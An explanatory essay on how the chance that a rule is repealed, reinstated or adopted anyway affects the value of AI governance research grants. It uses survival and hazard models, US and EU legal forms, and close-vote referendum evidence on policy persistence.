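# How the risk of repeal affects the value of AI governance research

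## Why a rule's lifespan matters to the value of research

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions through which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. A small field of researchers at universities, think tanks and non-profits studies what those rules should be, and philanthropic foundations pay for much of the work. A governance research grant funds research meant to change what governments or institutions do about AI.

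Coefficient Giving, a US funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one source of such grants. *Navigating Transformative AI* lists AI governance and policy among the work the funder supports to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. The grants pay for modest things. Open Philanthropy, for instance, recommended $636,000 over two years for the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, to publish papers, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. A briefing makes AI safer only if it changes a decision, and the decisions that funders most often hope for are rules. The value of the grant therefore depends on what happens to the rule, including how long it stays in force, which can be a short time. The 2023 US executive order on AI, for example, lasted under fifteen months.

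### From a grant to less risk

A research grant can improve safety in six steps: the research produces a finding or a draft text, officials use it, a rule is adopted, the rule stays in force for some years, those it covers comply, and their compliance reduces risk. If any step fails completely, the grant achieves nothing by this route.

Funders have the most control over the start of the chain. Coefficient Giving asks applicants for policy proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. It is harder to establish whether officials then use those proposals. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) says AI research has a good track record here, citing compute governance (rules that work through the chips and computing power behind AI), an academic idea that has informed national legislation. But it is a position paper arguing for more research, and it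 points to successes without counting the proposals that nobody used. It therefore shows that officials can take up research proposals, but not that they usually do.

Adopting a rule and complying with it are separate steps, though people often treat them as one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades oversight arrangements in tiers, has one criterion for a legal duty to report AI incidents and another for published official records that somebody received or handled a specific incident. A country can meet the first criterion for years without meeting the second.

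In a hypothetical case, a foundation gives a think tank $400,000 to study AI accidents. The think tank's report ends with two pages of draft legal text that would require any company running a large AI model to tell a government office within fifteen days when the model contributes to a death, a serious injury or a major breach of a computer network. Officials copy the text almost word for word, it becomes law, and companies comply. On average, two incident reports a year expose a fault that other companies share, and those companies repair it before it causes an accident of their own.

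If the rule is in force for one year, the grant has bought two repairs at $200,000 each, compared with forty at $10,000 each if it is in force for twenty years. The report, the officials and the day of adoption are the same in both cases, so a funder who measures success by counting adopted rules would rate them equally.

The ratio of twenty to one is only a first approximation. In the first year the office is still designing its forms and companies are still working out what they must report, so a rule that lasts a year may produce nothing. A collection of incidents also becomes more useful as it grows, because it takes several cases to reveal a pattern. Both effects make the ratio larger. The ratio is smaller if most of the serious accidents will happen in the next five years, because the last fifteen years of the rule then add little. A funder who believes this should worry a good deal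 about the next change of government and hardly at all about repeal in the 2040s.

In the example, the final link, from compliance to less risk, depends on the assumption about repairs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how this link works in real reporting systems, where aggregated reports from developers and users narrow the gap between what industry and government know and let the two coordinate on fixes. Later that year, California enacted a law that includes a duty to report critical safety incidents. This order of events fits the chain but does not establish that the report caused the law.

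### Who can undo a rule

How long a rule lasts depends partly on its legal form, which determines who can end it and how many others must agree.

An executive order is a written directive from the US president. If it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gives the president, it has the force of law, and it does not lapse when its author leaves office. But a later president can revoke it with a new order. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that this normally requires no delay or consultation with the other branches, unless Congress has written the old order into statute. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, or refuse to fund it. It seldom needs to or can, because a president who shares Congress's dislike of an order can revoke it alone, and one who disagrees can veto the bill. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), from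 the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, concludes that policies made by executive order may be less likely to persist from one administration to the next than policies made by other means.

Agency guidance is easy to remove. In guidance, a federal agency tells the public how it interprets a law or plans to use its discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that guidance generally isn't binding, so an agency can issue or withdraw it without first asking for public comment. A new president can tell agencies to start withdrawing it immediately.

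Agencies also write regulations, which do bind. To repeal one, an agency generally has to repeat the steps it took to make it: publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones and issue a final text. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, add that the agency must give good reasons for the change and address earlier factual findings that weigh against it, and that courts review a repeal as closely as a new rule. Congress also has a fast-track repeal procedure under the Congressional Review Act.

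No president can alone repeal a federal statute, which is a law passed by Congress. Both chambers have to pass a new bill and send it to the president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces how strictly the Supreme Court applies this process. In 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, a device in hundreds of statutes that let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision by their own vote. The Court said in a later case that after Congress has enacted a law, it can control the law's execution "only indirectly—by passing new legislation".

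The Senate is a further obstacle to repeal because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block a repeal as well as a new law. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027 and disagree among themselves about changing the threshold. A simple majority is enough to lower it, which would make an AI statute easier to pass and easier for the next majority to repeal.

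A state's legislature can repeal a state statute, ordinarily with the governor's signature, and in some states voters can repeal it by ballot. Congress can also displace it, which is called preemption. The president has less power than Congress to do this and cannot remove a state law with a signature alone. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a legal advocacy group's primer, notes that a federal agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it, and that an executive order must itself be valid to preempt state law.

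An EU regulation resembles a US federal statute more than a US agency regulation. It binds directly in every member state. Under Article 289 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt a regulation jointly on a proposal from the European Commission. Amending or repealing it requires the same process, so no single election gives one person the power to repeal it. Parliament and the Council cannot start the process themselves. If they fail to agree, a new attempt requires a new Commission proposal, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024).

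Courts can strike down any of these instruments if it exceeds the powers of whoever made it. Otherwise, the easier an instrument is to adopt, the easier it generally is to remove, so a funder has to weigh a rule's chance of adoption against how long it might last. An executive order may be achievable this year when a statute is not, but the next president can quickly revoke it. The risk of repeal also depends on whether anybody will want one, and a statute that a determined majority hates may be repealed sooner than an obscure order.

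### How a rule stops working

A rule ends most simply when the people with authority over it cancel it, either by issuing a new order (revocation) or by passing a new law (repeal). Preemption leaves a state law in place but without effect wherever federal law displaces it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer preemption, for example because a company could not obey both laws at once. Congress can also write a savings clause that protects some state laws. A federal reporting requirement might therefore displace stricter state requirements, or set a minimum and displace only weaker ones.

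Many laws start to apply months or years after their adoption, to give companies and officials time to prepare. Before then, legislators can postpone the start date or rewrite the text. An EU law "enters into force" soon after publication but has legal effect only from its later "date of application". Below, "in force" means legally operative, so an EU duty is in force only from the date it applies. According to Bowers and Sheffner, US courts have treated an agency's suspension of a published regulation's effective date as equivalent to amending or repealing the regulation.

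A rule can also lose much or all of its effect while staying on the books. Legislators can weaken its requirements. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether companies should have to report only serious incidents, as under the EU's AI Act, or every incident and near miss. A government that switched from requiring all of these reports to requiring only the serious ones would still have an incident-reporting law, but it would receive far fewer reports. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) listed selective enforcement of the laws among an incoming president's options in its advice to clients. Congress can get a similar result by denying an executive order funding, which leaves the order in place but without effect.

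A rule can become obsolete without anyone deciding to change it. The hypothetical rule covers companies that run large models. If small models become capable of the same harm, the rule won't apply to them, and it can gradually lose its value even if every company it covers complies fully.

From here on, the evidence concerns revocation or repeal, preemption and delay. Each of these usually leaves a dated public act, so we can tell when a rule stopped or failed to start. Dilution, non-enforcement and obsolescence happen gradually and often leave no date. Counts of years in force therefore tend to overstate how long weakened rules were effective. They can also understate a rule's effect, since a company that has built a reporting system may keep using it after the duty ends, but it would be rash to assume that the two errors cancel out.

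### Will it last, and would it have come anyway?

Suppose the invented rule stays in force for twenty years and leads to the full forty repairs. The grant may still deserve little of the credit, because legislators might have adopted the same rule three years later, after a bad accident, even without the think tank's report. In that case the grant brought the rule forward by three years and, at two repairs a year, accounts for six of the forty.

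The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant, or without the rule's adoption, and the two can differ. If a second think tank had an equally good draft ready that month, the rule would have passed on the same day without the grant, so the grant made no difference even if the rule had a large effect. Or the grant may have been necessary for this particular law, but another legislature was going to pass an equivalent anyway. A funder wants to know how many extra years the rule, or something close to it, was in force because of the grant.

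Whether a rule will last and whether it would have come anyway are separate questions, and either can greatly reduce the estimated value of the research behind it. If a new government repeals a rule after a year, the research has produced only a year of benefit, even if nobody else would ever have proposed the rule. The benefit is about as small when a rule lasts for decades but would have passed next spring without the research. A funder who fears repeal has reason to seek a more durable legal form or support in both parties, while one who suspects that the rule is inevitable would do better to move to a subject that others neglect.

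Some evidence bears on the second question but not the first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) searched the rules of twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, for duties to report serious AI incidents. Of 105 entries, 27 recorded a provision that imposes or recommends such a duty and 78 recorded none. Australia and the United Kingdom each had more than forty provisions across the study's four areas, but two each on incident reporting. Governments that take an interest in AI evidently don't always adopt such rules unprompted, which is mildly encouraging for a funder who wants to cause one. But the count is a snapshot from 2026, so it doesn't show how many of those gaps will close by 2030 without anyone's grant, or how long the 27 provisions will last.

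A rule that is likely to last may also have been likely to pass without the grant, because broad support both protects a rule from repeal and makes it more likely that somebody would have passed it anyway. A rule that passes narrowly because of one official's enthusiasm is less likely to have had another route into law, and it is probably more exposed to repeal when that official leaves. Anyone who credits a grant with a rule that is sure to last and could not have passed without the grant needs evidence for each claim.

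## The arithmetic of repeal, reinstatement and half-life

A rule's lifespan and its counterfactual both enter the same sum. For a grant aimed at a single rule, the expected value is

V = P × ∫ b(t) × [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

Here t is time in years from the date the rule would take effect. P is the chance that the grant turns non-adoption into adoption. If a bill has a 30% chance of passing without the grant and a 35% chance with it, P is 5%, not 35%. The term b(t) is the amount of risk per year that the rule removes at time t if it is in force. S₁(t) is the chance that the rule is in force at time t if legislators adopt it now, and S₀(t) is the chance that the rule or a near equivalent is in force then if they don't. The integral adds up the product over all future years.

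When b is the same every year, the formula reduces to P × b × extra years in force, where the extra years are the area between the curves S₁ and S₀. The hypothetical incident-reporting rule led to two repairs a year. With a P of 10% and four extra years in force, the grant would be worth 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8 repairs. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the rates and odds below without a named source.

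*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) uses a similar breakdown for the long-run effects of present choices. It multiplies three quantities: significance, the average value of each extra year; persistence, the number of years the thing lasts; and contingency, the share of those years that would not have happened otherwise. If the twenty-year incident-reporting rule would have passed three years later anyway and ended on the same date, its persistence is 20 and its contingency is 3/20.

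The safe procedure for a funder who is unsure of these quantities is to work out S₁ − S₀ separately for each case and then average the results. Multiplying the average of each quantity can produce a large error for policy because, as MacAskill and colleagues warn, the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. Suppose a bill is equally likely to be a popular measure that lasts forty years with a contingency of 5%, or an unpopular one that lasts two years with a contingency of 90%. The popular measure yields 2 extra years and the unpopular one 1.8, an average of 1.9. Multiplying the average persistence (21 years) by the average contingency (47.5%) gives about ten years, which is about five times too high because it ignores the fact that the longer-lasting measure is also more likely to have passed anyway.

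### Hazard, half-life and mean life

Statisticians describe how long things last with two linked quantities. The survival function is the chance that something is still working at a given age, and the hazard rate is the rate of failure at that age among things that have lasted that long. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) sets out both for computer hard drives, using records of 31,881 failures in 2.0 million drive-years, an average of about 1.6% a year. For a rule, the hazard rate λ is the chance per year that it ends, given that it is still in force.

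In the simplest case the hazard is constant, so a rule that has lasted ten years is exactly as likely to end next year as a new one. If nobody ever brings the rule back, then

S₁(t) = e^(−λt)

half-life = ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ

mean life = 1 / λ

At λ = 0.2, the half-life is 3.5 years and the mean life is 5 years. The mean is longer because some rules last far beyond the half-life, and 14% would still be in force after ten years.

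A hazard rate λ of 0.2 corresponds to an 18% chance of repeal each year. The chance is slightly below 20% because λ is a continuous rate and the pool of surviving rules shrinks during the year. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2019), a philosophical paper on whether people can predictably improve the far future, gives the conversion as λ = −ln(1 − a), where a is the annual chance. For rates of a few per cent, the difference is too small to matter.

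An estimate of λ from real rules has to include the rules that are still in force. Amer and Long call a drive that is still running when the records stop "right-censored", and they point out that leaving such drives out makes drives look worse than they are. Leaving out surviving rules likewise makes rules look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a researcher follows ten new rules for four years. Legislators repeal four of them, after two years on average, and six are still in force at the end. The repealed rules alone give a mean life of two years. The correct estimate divides the four repeals by the total time at risk, which is 4 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 32 rule-years. That gives a hazard of 0.125 per year and a mean life of eight years, if the hazard is constant.

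A list of the laws in force leads to the opposite error, because it leaves out laws of the same age that legislators have already repealed. Amer and Long have a similar problem with drives that were already in service when the records began, so they count each drive only from the age at which it first appears in the records.

### Why a rule that comes back adds fewer years

Governments sometimes bring back what their predecessors revoked. Let μ be the chance per year that a missing rule comes into force, and suppose for now that it is the same whether the rule is missing because somebody repealed it or because it never passed. The chance S that the rule is in force then changes at the rate

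dS/dt = −λS + μ(1 − S)

The term −λS is the loss from repeals, and μ(1 − S) is the gain from adoptions where the rule is missing. S₁ and S₀ both follow this equation. They differ only in where they start, since S₁ is 1 at time zero and S₀ is 0. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other cancels the constant μ and leaves

d(S₁ − S₀)/dt = −(λ + μ)(S₁ − S₀)

S₁(t) − S₀(t) = e^(−(λ+μ)t)

extra years in force = 1 / (λ + μ)

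With λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, adoption adds 1/(0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 3.3 years to the expected time the rule is in force. If repeal were final and nobody else would ever have adopted the rule, adoption would add 1/0.2 = 5 years.

The possibility of reinstatement reduces the gain from adopting a rule now, even though it keeps the rule in force for longer. Over the first twenty years, a rule adopted now would be in force for an expected 8.9 years, compared with 4.9 if it could never return after a repeal. But a country that rejected the rule today would also have it for an expected 5.6 of those twenty years, because whatever would bring the rule back after a repeal would also bring it in for the first time. Reinstatement therefore adds 4 years if the country adopts the rule now and 5.6 years if it doesn't, which narrows the difference between the two from 4.9 years to 3.3.

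Engineers use the same two-state model for machines that break down and get repaired. Stock, Haberl and colleagues (2025), in *POMDP-Based Routing for DTNs with Partial Knowledge and Dependent Failures*, apply it to nodes in communications networks like those used in space. In their example, the failure rate is 0.05 and the repair rate 0.1 per unit of time, and a node that was working eight units ago has a 76.7% chance of working now. Their equations give 46.6% for a node that was broken eight units ago. The gap between the two nodes has shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 30 in that time. For old enough observations, Stock and colleagues ignore the node's last known state and use the long-run average. The effect of today's vote on whether a rule is in force later fades in the same way.

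The same result follows from imagining two histories of a country, identical except that legislators adopt the rule in one and reject it in the other. The same later events then happen in both. A successful repeal campaign leaves neither history with the rule, and a successful adoption campaign leaves both with it, so the two histories are the same after the first such event. These events arrive at a combined rate of λ + μ, so the difference lasts 1/(λ + μ) years on average. Tarsney builds his model of long-term influence on this idea, calling the events "exogenous nullifying events" and treating their rate as a discount on the value of anything meant to make a lasting difference. The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* notes that the model could also apply to efforts to improve political institutions.

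The word "half-life" can therefore mean three things for one rule. At the rates above, the chance that the rule has survived without interruption halves in 3.5 years. The chance that it is in force, counting reinstatements, falls to a half after 4.6 years and never drops below a third. The effect of adoption, S₁ − S₀, halves in 2.3 years. Only the half-life of the effect translates directly into a grant's value, and studies of narrowly passed and narrowly failed referendums are designed to measure it. Records of revoked orders and repealed statutes usually supply only the half-life of uninterrupted survival. Using that figure in the formula as though it described the effect implicitly sets μ to zero.

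If λ is zero, no one ever repeals the rule and the extra years are 1/μ. This is the speed-up assumption, which treats a policy win as bringing forward a rule that would have come anyway. At μ = 0.1, the win brings the rule forward by ten years on average. Adding a repeal hazard of 0.2 cuts this to 3.3 years, so a funder who ignores repeal would overstate the extra years threefold.

The weakest part of the derivation is the use of one rate for both first adoption and return. A repeal may leave behind a finished text and experienced officials, which make a return easier, or an organised opposition, which makes it harder. Let ρ be the rate of return after a repeal, and keep μ for first adoption. The country that rejects the rule today then goes through the same sequence of adoption, repeal and return as the country that adopts it, but starts 1/μ years later on average. What it loses is that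 delay multiplied by the long-run share of time that the rule is in force:

extra years in force = (1/μ) × ρ / (λ + ρ)

With μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a return rate ρ of 0.1 again means that adopting the rule now adds 3.3 years in force. A rate of 0.05 gives 2 years, and 0.2 gives 5. If repeal is final, ρ is zero and adoption now adds no years in total. The rule is in force for an expected five years whether it is adopted now or later, and the grant only brings those years forward by an expected ten. That may still be worth a great deal, but all of the value then comes from timing.

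### When the benefits fall

A year in force is worth more at some dates than at others, so b(t) is inside the integral. Suppose three rules have half-lives of 50 years, 5 years and 15 months, and that nobody else would ever have adopted them and nobody would reinstate them, so S₀ and μ are both zero. The table shows their expected years in force if all the benefit falls in the first five years, if it all falls in the next five, and with no time limit.

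| Half-life of the rule | Hazard per year | Years in force, years 0 to 5 | Years in force, years 5 to 10 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.014 | 4.83 | 4.51 | 72.1 |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 3.61 | 1.80 | 7.2 |
| 1.25 years | 0.555 | 1.69 | 0.11 | 1.8 |

The most durable rule has a half-life forty times that of the most fragile. If the benefits fall in the first five years, the durable rule is worth less than three times as much as the fragile one, because even the fragile rule is in force for much of that time. If the benefits fall in years 5 to 10, it is worth about forty times as much. The effect of the same record of repeals on a funder's decision can therefore range from modest to decisive, depending on when the funder expects the dangerous period to come. A funder who expects it within five years would gain more by raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 15% than by replacing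 the most fragile rule with the most durable one.

Benefits may also fade gradually, for example because the technology changes and the rule becomes obsolete. If b shrinks at a constant rate δ per year, the effective number of extra years becomes 1/(λ + μ + δ). With λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, a slow fade of 5% a year gives 2.9 years, compared with 20 if there were no repeal and no later adoption. A fast fade of 50% a year gives 1.25 years, compared with 2, so political durability matters much less for a rule that would soon be obsolete anyway.

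### Repeal that comes with elections

The risk that an executive order will be revoked is low while the president who signed it is in office and jumps when another party takes over, so a constant hazard describes it poorly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next election brings in a new party, and an 80% chance that a president from that party revokes the order. The chance of revocation is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, so the order has a 60% chance of surviving the handover.

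Spreading this risk evenly over a four-year term gives a constant hazard of 0.128 per year. For an order signed on a president's first day, this correctly gives a 60% chance of survival after four years. But for an order signed a year before the handover, it greatly overstates the chance of survival just after the handover, giving 88% when the true figure is 60%.

The order's expected life therefore depends on when it is signed. If the same odds recur every four years, an order signed at the start of a term lasts 4/0.4 = 10 years on average, and one signed a year before the next handover lasts 7. In the first five years after signing, the first order is expected to be in force for 4.6 years and the second for 3.4. If research reaches officials three years into a term, an order based on it misses three years in which repeal is unlikely.

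Suppose each election also has a 20% chance of producing a government that adopts the rule if it is not already in force. The difference the order makes to the chance that the rule is in force then shrinks by 60% at each election instead of 40%, and the extra years from an order signed at the start of a term fall from 10 to 4/0.6 = 6.7. As with constant rates, the denominator is the chance of repeal plus the chance of later adoption.

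Elections also make the repeal risks of different rules correlated. Suppose a funder has helped to bring about ten orders, each with a 60% chance of surviving the next election, so the expected number of survivors is six. If the risks were independent, there would be a 5% chance that three or fewer survived. But all ten orders depend on the same election. Suppose the governing party has a 50% chance of winning, in which case all ten survive, and a new party would revoke each order independently with a probability of 80%, leaving two on average. The chance of three or fewer survivors is then 44%.

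Amer and Long measured the effect of leaving such shared risks out of forecasts of hard drive failures. In some years, all the drives of one model fail unusually often. On 169 well-observed combinations of drive model and year, forecast ranges meant to contain 95% of the annual failure counts contained only 44% when the forecasts ignored this yearly variation, and 92% when they included it. Policy forecasts that ignore shared risks will also give ranges that are too narrow, though the size of the error will differ. Correlation doesn't matter to a funder that simply adds up expected benefits, but one that wants some of its work to survive any given election should not put everything into executive orders.

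### Averaging over an unknown hazard

Nobody knows λ for a new kind of rule. A funder might think an AI statute is equally likely to have a half-life of 50 years, like an established regulatory law, or 1.25 years, like a contested order. The mean lives are 72.1 and 1.8 years, so the expected life is their average, 37 years. Averaging the hazards first would understate this by a factor of more than ten, because the average of 0.014 and 0.555 is 0.284, and the mean life at that hazard is only 3.5 years.

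The correct figure for the whole life is 37 years. The chance that a rule is in force at some date is the average of its chances under each hypothesis, so the funder has to average the survival curves. Averaging the hazards assumes that every rule is moderately fragile, which the funder had ruled out. Averaging the half-lives also gives the wrong answer once the benefits have a time limit.

| Method, with half-lives of 1.25 and 50 years at even odds | Years 0 to 5 | Years 5 to 10 | Whole life |
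|---|---|---|---|
| Average the years in force (correct) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 37.0 |
| Average the hazards first | 2.7 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Average the half-lives first | 4.7 | 4.1 | 37.0 |

The 37-year figure is correct but needs careful interpretation, because nearly all of it comes from the durable case, and three quarters of the durable rule's expected life lies more than twenty years away. A funder who thinks the benefits of an AI rule will mostly come within a decade should use the first two columns, where the methods disagree far less.

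The same mathematics appears in the economics of discounting, which concerns how much less to value benefits that come later. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that when the right interest rate is uncertain, the lowest possible rate should, in a well-defined sense, be used for the most distant part of a project. At a high rate, distant benefits count for almost nothing, so nearly all of their expected value comes from the low-rate case. Economists have argued about what exactly to average when the rates are interest rates, but that dispute doesn't arise for the survival of a rule, because averaging probabilities over hypotheses is ordinary probability theory.

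### Why old rules look safer

In the example with two possible half-lives, the overall hazard falls with age even though the hazard under each hypothesis is constant. The overall hazard starts at 0.284. After five years, 6% of fragile rules would remain, compared with 93% of durable ones, so a rule still in force is very probably durable, and its hazard is 0.048. After ten years, the hazard is 0.016. Tarsney makes the same point about his own model, where the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far favours the hypotheses on which the risk is small.

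The same thing happens in a mixed population of fragile and robust rules, even if the risk to each rule never changes. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe a population in which 80% face a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. The observed hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk group drops out. They also discuss released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. Each person's risk might be declining, but there could equally be two groups with steady risks, "the reformed and the incorrigible", with the incorrigible returning to prison first.

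The effect has misled people who analysed real data. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* describes the statistician Frank Proschan's study of equipment failure times on several aeroplanes.

According to the 2007 paper, a constant failure rate fitted each plane's data well, though the rate seemed to differ from plane to plane. When Proschan pooled the data, a test detected a falling failure rate, even though the rate need not have been falling for any individual plane.

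A funder could explain the low repeal rate of old laws in two ways. Laws may become entrenched as companies adapt and officials build careers around them, in which case a new rule is worth defending through its first years, when repeal is most likely. Or the fragile laws may already have been repealed, in which case carrying a fragile rule past one election leaves it just as exposed at the next. Vaupel and Yashin caution that taking the population's pattern at face value can produce bad policy advice when the outcome depends on how individuals respond. Under either explanation, the hazard of old laws understates the initial risk to a new rule. In the example with two half-lives, using the five-year survivors' hazard of 0.048 would understate it sixfold.

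Lifetimes alone usually cannot settle which explanation is right. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, hidden differences in risk can generally be identified only when several individuals share the same risk level or the same individual fails more than once. Few laws end more than once, so a researcher has to group them by something known beforehand, such as their legal form or margin of passage, and check whether the hazard still falls with age within each group.

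## What close votes show about how long policies last

Official records show when legislators passed and repealed a law, so a researcher can estimate S₁, the chance that an adopted rule is still in force. S₀ is harder to estimate because no state both adopts and rejects the same rule on the same day. Researchers can address this by comparing very close votes. If one ballot measure wins 50.3% of the vote and another wins 49.7%, the difference may be due to the weather or the other contests on the ballot. The measures that narrowly lost then show roughly what would have happened to the narrow winners if they had lost.

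The economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied this idea to US referendums in *Persistence in policy: evidence from close votes*. This was his job market paper at Stanford University, the work a new economics PhD shows to prospective employers. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *Persistence in policy* (2023), presents the paper as the first systematic evidence on whether voters' or legislators' decisions still affect policy decades later. Freitas-Groff now investigates AI grants, according to Longview's *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff*.

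### How the comparison works

Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies put to referendum since 1900 in a subset of US states, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. He traced the legal history of each policy to see whether it, or a version of it, was in effect in later years. When he announced the paper in 2023, he gave the example of income tax, which Oregon had and Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made almost a century earlier.

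His statistical method is a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots the later outcome against the vote share, fits one line to the measures that failed and another to those that passed, and calculates the gap between the lines at the threshold for passing. Comparing all passed measures with all failed ones would mix the effect of passing with the effect of popularity, since a measure that wins 70% of the vote will probably have more supporters in later years too. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, ran both kinds of comparison on local votes to fund land preservation, and the results differed by an order of magnitude.

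The method fails if measures just above the threshold differ from those just below it for some reason other than luck, for example because officials can manipulate the count. In their own data, Gill and colleagues found that municipalities on either side of the threshold had similar incomes, education levels and other characteristics, and a formal test showed no sign of results bunching on one side. Manipulating a statewide vote is presumably harder than manipulating a municipal one.

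### A gap of forty points after a century

Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a referendum makes a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or 100 years later. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed are in effect, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

If every passed measure takes effect, the share of measures in effect just after the vote is 100 percentage points higher among those that passed than among those that failed. Over the following century, repeal narrows this gap by a little over 20 points, and the later adoption of measures that first failed narrows it by almost 40. A funder who considered only repeal would therefore overlook nearly two thirds of the loss in this sample.

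Many policies that narrowly lose a vote pass within a few years or decades, after which the share that has passed levels off. Gill and colleagues measured the first five years using 1,640 land-preservation votes in 1,031 municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Municipalities that barely rejected a measure held 0.47 more votes on the subject over the next five years than those that barely approved one, and passed 0.28 more measures. The researchers conclude that over a quarter of the municipalities that fail go on to pass a later measure. Even so, their land-preservation funding never catches up, on average, with that of the places that approved a measure the first time.

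Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. This must be the half-life of the effect, S₁ − S₀, because nearly 80% of the policies that passed are in place after 100 years. He also finds that the effect fades more slowly as it ages. If it faded at a constant rate, a gap of 40 points after a century would imply a half-life of 76 years, so a half-life of 50 years means that it fades faster at first and more slowly later.

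He concludes that passing a policy probably adds at least 100 years in force, but much of this appears to be extrapolation. In a rough reconstruction, the gap shrinks at a constant percentage rate from 100 points to 50 over the first fifty years, then at a slower constant rate to 40 over the next fifty. Passing the policy then adds 36 years in force in the first half-century and 22 in the second. If the slower rate continued forever, it would add another 90 years, bringing the total to about 148. Roughly three fifths of that total comes from a period that nobody has observed. The estimate of the gap after a hundred years can draw only on votes held before about 1923, because a hundred years had not yet passed since later ones.

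### A campaign that nobody else would run

The 40-point effect comes from getting an existing proposal passed. Had the proposal failed, its supporters would often have tried again, and their later successes count towards S₀. For a funder considering a campaign that nobody else would run, now or in the future, Freitas-Groff estimates that success raises the chance that the policy is in place later by around 60 points.

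He gets this figure with a method that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein developed in 2010 to study referendums on school spending. The method addresses a problem that Ruggieri (2023) explains in *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity*. A school district may reject a spending measure one year and approve another the next, so a later comparison between narrow winners and narrow losers can mix the effects of both votes. Economists in this field usually want the effect that the first approval would have if no later measures were approved.

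The correction is simple if a policy that passes on the third attempt is as likely to last as one that passes on the first. In a hypothetical example, narrow losers are 30 points more likely than narrow winners to pass the measure at a later vote, and the observed gap between the two groups is 42 points. If θ is the effect of a single passage, the losers' later successes reduce the gap by 0.3θ, so 42 = θ − 0.3θ, and θ is 60 points.

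Freitas-Groff admits that the assumption is fairly strong. Places that try again and win are unlikely to be a random sample. Ruggieri treats a district that approves spending on the second vote as a different type from one that keeps rejecting it, and a policy may well last longer in the first type. Freitas-Groff is more confident that a campaign on a subject nobody else is pursuing has a larger effect than passing a measure already on the ballot.

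The 60-point figure also assumes that the campaign succeeds, so a funder still has to multiply it by P, the chance that the grant turns failure into success. The 40-point figure is the better guide for a well-known AI proposal that several organisations support, because somebody would probably try again after a defeat. The 60-point figure suits a neglected proposal, such as a technical reporting rule that only one think tank has thought of.

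### Why the results of close votes last

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A measure tends to reach the ballot when political interest in it is unusually high. Interest then drops back towards its normal level, and few people care enough to repeal the policy if it passed or revive it if it failed. Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation, describes a game-theoretic model based on this "time-varying political interest". He found no evidence for two other explanations, that people change their minds in response to a policy or that a policy creates its own support over time.

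If Freitas-Groff is right, policies that keep attracting attention should persist less. Measures that had more news coverage before the election cycle, or that directly affected more people, did have less persistent effects. The difference is not dramatic, though he thinks it could matter in extreme cases. Little else predicted persistence. The results were similar across topics and political orientations, and the size of a policy's impact made no difference, whether he judged it himself on a five-point scale or used official projections of its effect on the budget. This counts against the idea that the policies last only because they are trivial.

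Sorting could also explain why the rate of change slows, as in Vaupel and Yashin's example of released prisoners. In the first decade, activists may settle the fate of the few policies they care about, leaving a majority that never interested anyone. The similarity between different kinds of policy makes this explanation less likely, but researchers can compare policies only on recorded characteristics.

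### Legislation, weaker versions and lopsided votes

Legislatures write most AI statutes, so the results for legislation matter more to a governance funder than those for referendums. Freitas-Groff gathered new data on the US Congress and on referendums abroad, and used existing data on state legislatures. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, his summary of the paper, reports similar persistence in all of them. But these samples are much smaller and end earlier, so they are far weaker evidence for effects that last a century.

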